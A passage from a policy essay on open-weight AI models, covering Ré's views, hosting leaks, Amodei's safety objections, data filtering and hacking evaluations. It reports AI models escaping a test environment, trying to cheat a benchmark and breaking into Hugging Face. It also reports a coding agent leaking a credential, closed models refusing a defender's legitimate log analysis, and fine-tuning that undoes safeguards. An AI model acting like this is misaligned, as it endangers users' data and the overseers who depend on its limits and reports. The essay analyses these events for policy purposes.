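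Chinese developers have made much of the recent progress in open models. Meta helped make open-weight language models popular with Llama in 2023, but DeepSeek drew attention to China's approach in early 2025. Four of the five open models that Together praised in its 2026 funding announcement come from Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the leading American labs could lose ground if Chinese models are the easiest for the rest of the world to adopt. Stanford's James Landay is less sure that China's lead will last and expects competition to push the big American companies to release better open models. Thinking Machines, a new American entrant, released its first model, Inkling, two days before Moonshot unveiled K3.

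Chinese competition eases Ré's 2023 worry about corporate control, since it gives customers strong models that no American company controls. But still only a few organizations can train a model like K3. The supply of AI good enough for everyday work has probably become less concentrated, but there is little sign that the development of the best models has.

K3 is also too big for almost anyone to run. Even compressed, its 2.8 trillion weights need about eleven times the memory of that $3,499 Mac Studio, so ordinary users have to go through Moonshot or another hosting company. Users of the strongest open models therefore usually have to trust a host with whatever they type. This dependence on hosts fits Ré's remark that delivering a service matters more than having the model.

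### The leak at Together

In November 2026, Together itself showed how that trust can fail. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) tells customers that some of the prompts they sent in June and July had leaked. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), Together had saved samples of requests to three Chinese models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, for software testing. One of the company's AI coding agents then put a credential for the private store that held them into a public code repository. Somebody found the credential and downloaded the samples before Together removed it.

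The intruder searched the prompts for passwords and keys to other services, and tried them. Five were decoys from the security firm Dragos. Together says it has no reason to believe that the data spread further and understands that the samples have been deleted. When it published the notice, it was still checking whether the samples contained sensitive personal information. Data retention is now off by default for new accounts, but existing customers with sensitive prompts have to check the setting themselves.

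Other hosts had problems too. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that Dragos sent out two million prompts containing decoys and found breaches at three providers, as well as cases in which a service ignored a customer's instruction to keep no data. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, responded by dropping three of them and removing 125 listings from its no-retention option, some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Another host, Novita, admitted forwarding some requests to MiniMax's own service, so a customer who had picked Novita to avoid sending data to MiniMax may have sent it there anyway.

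Closed models carry a similar risk, because they also run on somebody else's computers. But the wide choice of hosts, one of the main attractions of open weights, leaves customers with more companies to check and few ways to do it. Saad-Falcon and Narayan describe a partial remedy called Secure Minions. It runs the cloud half of a job inside a protected area of an Nvidia chip, where even the host's administrators can't read the text.

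## How does his case meet the safety and misuse objections?

A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. If it finds a flaw, it can fix the model for everyone at once. A developer that releases weights has none of these powers over the copies people download.

### The objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026 that it is very difficult to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

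The guardrails are weak because anyone with the weights can keep training the model. A model has usually learned dangerous material before developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, and a little fine-tuning can get it to provide that material again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo existing protections. The paper's longest attack, about 10,000 steps on a small model, took 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, so 500 steps would take less than an hour. A model as big as Kimi K3 would need far more hardware. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken protections, so a company may do this by accident when it adapts a model to its own documents.

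Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but vaccinating a population takes much longer.

He doesn't want to ban open-weight models. He calls the ones without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and he points out that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The same test could still lead to different verdicts, because testers can reasonably judge a closed model with its safeguards on. They would have to judge an open model without its safeguards, since some users will remove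 them.

Anthropic sells closed models, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal.

Neither he nor the industry letter he was answering mentions Ré. Readers have to infer an exchange between the two men from texts written more than three years apart.

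### Gunpowder or plutonium?

Ré comes closest to replying to these objections in *Is AI Rare or Everywhere?*, a March 2023 blog post. He asked whether only one narrow recipe produces a foundation model or many do. He noticed that almost every group that tried reached similar performance in a reasonable time, and that the gaps between leaders and laggards closed fairly quickly. Scientists in some fields worry that nobody can reproduce their results, but people worried that foundation models were "too easy to replicate".

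He also asked whether the transformer was essential. His group had worked on Hyena, which replaces the transformer's comparisons with long filters from signal processing and still handles language well. Ré concluded that researchers could have developed this kind of AI in many ways.

Ré addressed safety in three sentences near the end of his post. "Crudely: maybe AI is dangerous like gunpowder and not like nuclear weapons," he wrote. If people all over the world can mass-produce AI, it may need a very different kind of regulation. Governments control nuclear weapons by restricting a key ingredient such as plutonium, and he thought this "may not work with AI". He didn't describe what regulation would work instead, and he closed the post by saying he was writing to understand his own confusion.

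Ré's response to these objections is three hedged sentences, not a worked-out position, but other people have since reached a similar view. Swift (2026) argues in *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher* that safety by gatekeeping works only while the gatekeepers have a monopoly, and estimates that the best closed models lead by roughly three to six months.

Ré's argument is about whether anyone can control AI, so a developer can't use it to decide whether a particular model is safe to release. The fact that many laboratories can build a dangerous model doesn't mean many attackers can. A criminal who could never train a foundation model can download one, so releasing a model gives its capabilities to people who couldn't afford to train one.

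Delay has some value too. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quotes the British government's AI Security Institute, which thinks defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards. If the institute is right, a head start of a few months is worth having even though nobody can restrict those abilities permanently.

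### Are chips the scarce ingredient?

Later work supports Ré's point about designs. In November 2024, Ré and more than a dozen co-authors, including Nguyen and Poli, described a model of DNA called Evo in *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*, published in the journal Science. They trained more than 300 smaller models of four designs and found that the transformer did substantially worse than the others at every amount of computation tested. Evo combines 29 layers like Hyena's with three like the transformer's. But a new design doesn't help much if it needs the same scarce hardware, and training Evo took 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips for two weeks, then 128 of its older A100s for another two.

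The US government is now restricting that hardware more tightly. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 tries to limit this by requiring licenses. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects to take a year or longer between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses its overseas computing. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, was already late with a model of about 3 trillion weights, and one source thought the rule could push the launch into 2027.

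These predictions came a week after the rule took effect, and even if they prove right, development would continue, only more slowly. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If so, better designs can partly make up for missing chips, as Ré's argument would suggest.

His evidence from replication looks weaker than it did in 2023, though. The Business Times reports that Z.AI's large model is late partly because safeguards against distillation have improved. Some of the trailing developers have evidently been catching up through distillation, which depends on access that the leaders can restrict, so their progress doesn't show that anyone could have found the recipe alone.

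Ré seems to have become more willing to restrict chips, one of the ingredients for building AI models. In November 2025, he and his co-authors backed chip export controls as a way to compete with China, but such controls make sense only if restricting chips works at least somewhat. Amodei wants the same controls, partly because they would make it harder to train dangerous models where American law doesn't apply. They would not restrict weights that people have already downloaded.

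### How much does a release add?

Analysts usually judge a particular release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm the model adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to assess this risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their framework asks analysts to identify the threat and the likely attacker, then describe how serious the danger already is and what defenses exist. Analysts then show what the open model adds, consider how defenses could adapt, and state their assumptions. Percy Liang, one of Together's founders, was among the 25 authors, but Ré was not.

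The group checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. It added that an incomplete study could still be right. The method did not always favor openness. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little danger, but one that people can fine-tune to make sexual images of a specific person creates a new danger.

Researchers have been quicker to adopt the idea than to measure the extra risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models. A comparison on release day also misses what people do to the model afterward, such as fine-tuning away its protections. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the extra risk from open weights, compared with closed ones, as still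 unclear.

Another weakness of the method is that every release can pass while the total danger keeps rising, if each new model adds only a little to what the last one made possible.

How dangerous Kimi K3 appears depends heavily on what it is compared with. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested its hacking ability shortly before its weights were due to be released. In one test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The most capable models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

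In the other test, the models attacked a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of the earlier Chinese model GLM-5.2 at step 11 but well behind the best American models at 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten tries. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the models for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to break into.

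These results suggest that K3 added little to what AI could already do. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The tests didn't compare how much help an ordinary criminal would get from K3 and from a stronger model that may refuse.

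### When closed models refused to help

Refusals can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, found that same month. An AI agent broke into its systems through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal clusters of machines over a weekend.

Hugging Face wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, so the closed models' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than days and sent none of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that had refused much of the work.

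The attackers were OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, they had escaped from a test environment and were trying to cheat on a benchmark. Swift adds that OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests for the test. So keeping the weights private didn't prevent this attack, and access to open weights helped the victim respond.

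I think this is the best evidence for openness in the safety debate, but it is one incident in one field. Hugging Face also has an interest in open models, though it wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A closed lab could fix part of the problem by approving defenders in advance, and Anthropic already gives vetted partners a less restricted model. But a company under attack may not have time to apply, and it would still have to send its logs to someone else. The incident is also weak evidence about biology, where the defender's problem is making and delivering vaccines.

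### Can developers leave out the dangerous data?

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make an open model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. Their software searched the text for a list of suspicious biological terms. In the fuller version of the filter, a document with two or more of these terms went to a small model that classified it as a concern or not. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

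The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and scored no better than chance on the harder version of a test of hazardous biology knowledge. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as earlier protections could withstand.

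The weak point was that a filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer if O'Brien and colleagues supplied one. A second technique, which scrambles the model's internal handling of dangerous topics, blocked this. But every defense they tried failed when an attacker combined fine-tuning with supplied text. They note that someone who can find the right passage could often read it without a model's help, so the model may add little.

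The test covered factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon, and the models were small. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming. Still, filtering is the safety method that best fits Ré's data-centric approach. It also gives developers a reason to care about what goes into a training set before release, which LAION-5B's compilers learned to do only afterward.

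Ré was part of one project that did something similar. The Evo team trained its model on 2.7 million genomes from bacteria, other simple microbes and the viruses that infect them. For safety, the team left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants. The researchers kept viruses only if their classification indicated a microbial host, then removed 19 families and 12 broader orders, including the coronaviruses and poxviruses.

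They released the model and code anyway, "to promote transparency and begin a dialogue" with other scientists, and called for clear guidelines on responsible use. Hazy Research (2024) described Evo as joint work with Together AI and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization, and promised to release the dataset too. Ré is an author of the Science paper but not one of its two corresponding authors, and the paper doesn't record who proposed the exclusion, so it shows only that he put his name to an open release with a safety precaution. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that a similar exclusion made a successor, Evo 2, worse at predictions about human viruses, so such omissions can limit what a model does as released.

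### The July 2026 letter

These arguments intensified after Moonshot unveiled K3 and the Trump administration considered action against Chinese open models. Microsoft published the industry letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on July 24, and more than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by August 3. Together AI and SambaNova signed, but Ré didn't sign personally, since all the signatories are organizations. Snorkel AI isn't on the list.

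The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety", because many people can examine a model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards. They add that relying on a few closed models leaves a few points of failure, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, which the Hugging Face attack illustrates fairly well.

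Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customer control. He rejects the claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories were more cautious than that about safety in general, where they wrote "may", but they stated without qualification that open models "broaden defensive capability". Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants tests to settle it. He also mentions promising research, some of it Anthropic's, on making open-weight models safer.

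The practical disagreement is about when to impose protections. The signatories also favor evaluation, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. That rule is reasonable for a closed model, whose owner can respond once harm appears, but an open model's harms may be demonstrated only after millions of people have the weights. Amodei's tests before release address that problem better, though they could slow useful models if the tests were poorly designed or the threshold too low.

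Ré's 2023 post neither discusses testing nor rules it out, but his gunpowder comparison raises a problem for Amodei's plan. Amodei admits that the tests would have to be global and that even China's government would need to take part. He thinks China might, because biological weapons threaten it too. If only a few companies with huge clusters of chips can build dangerous models, a handful of governments could enforce such an agreement. It would be much harder to enforce if cheaper designs let hundreds of groups build them, a future Ré thought possible and, for other reasons, hoped for.
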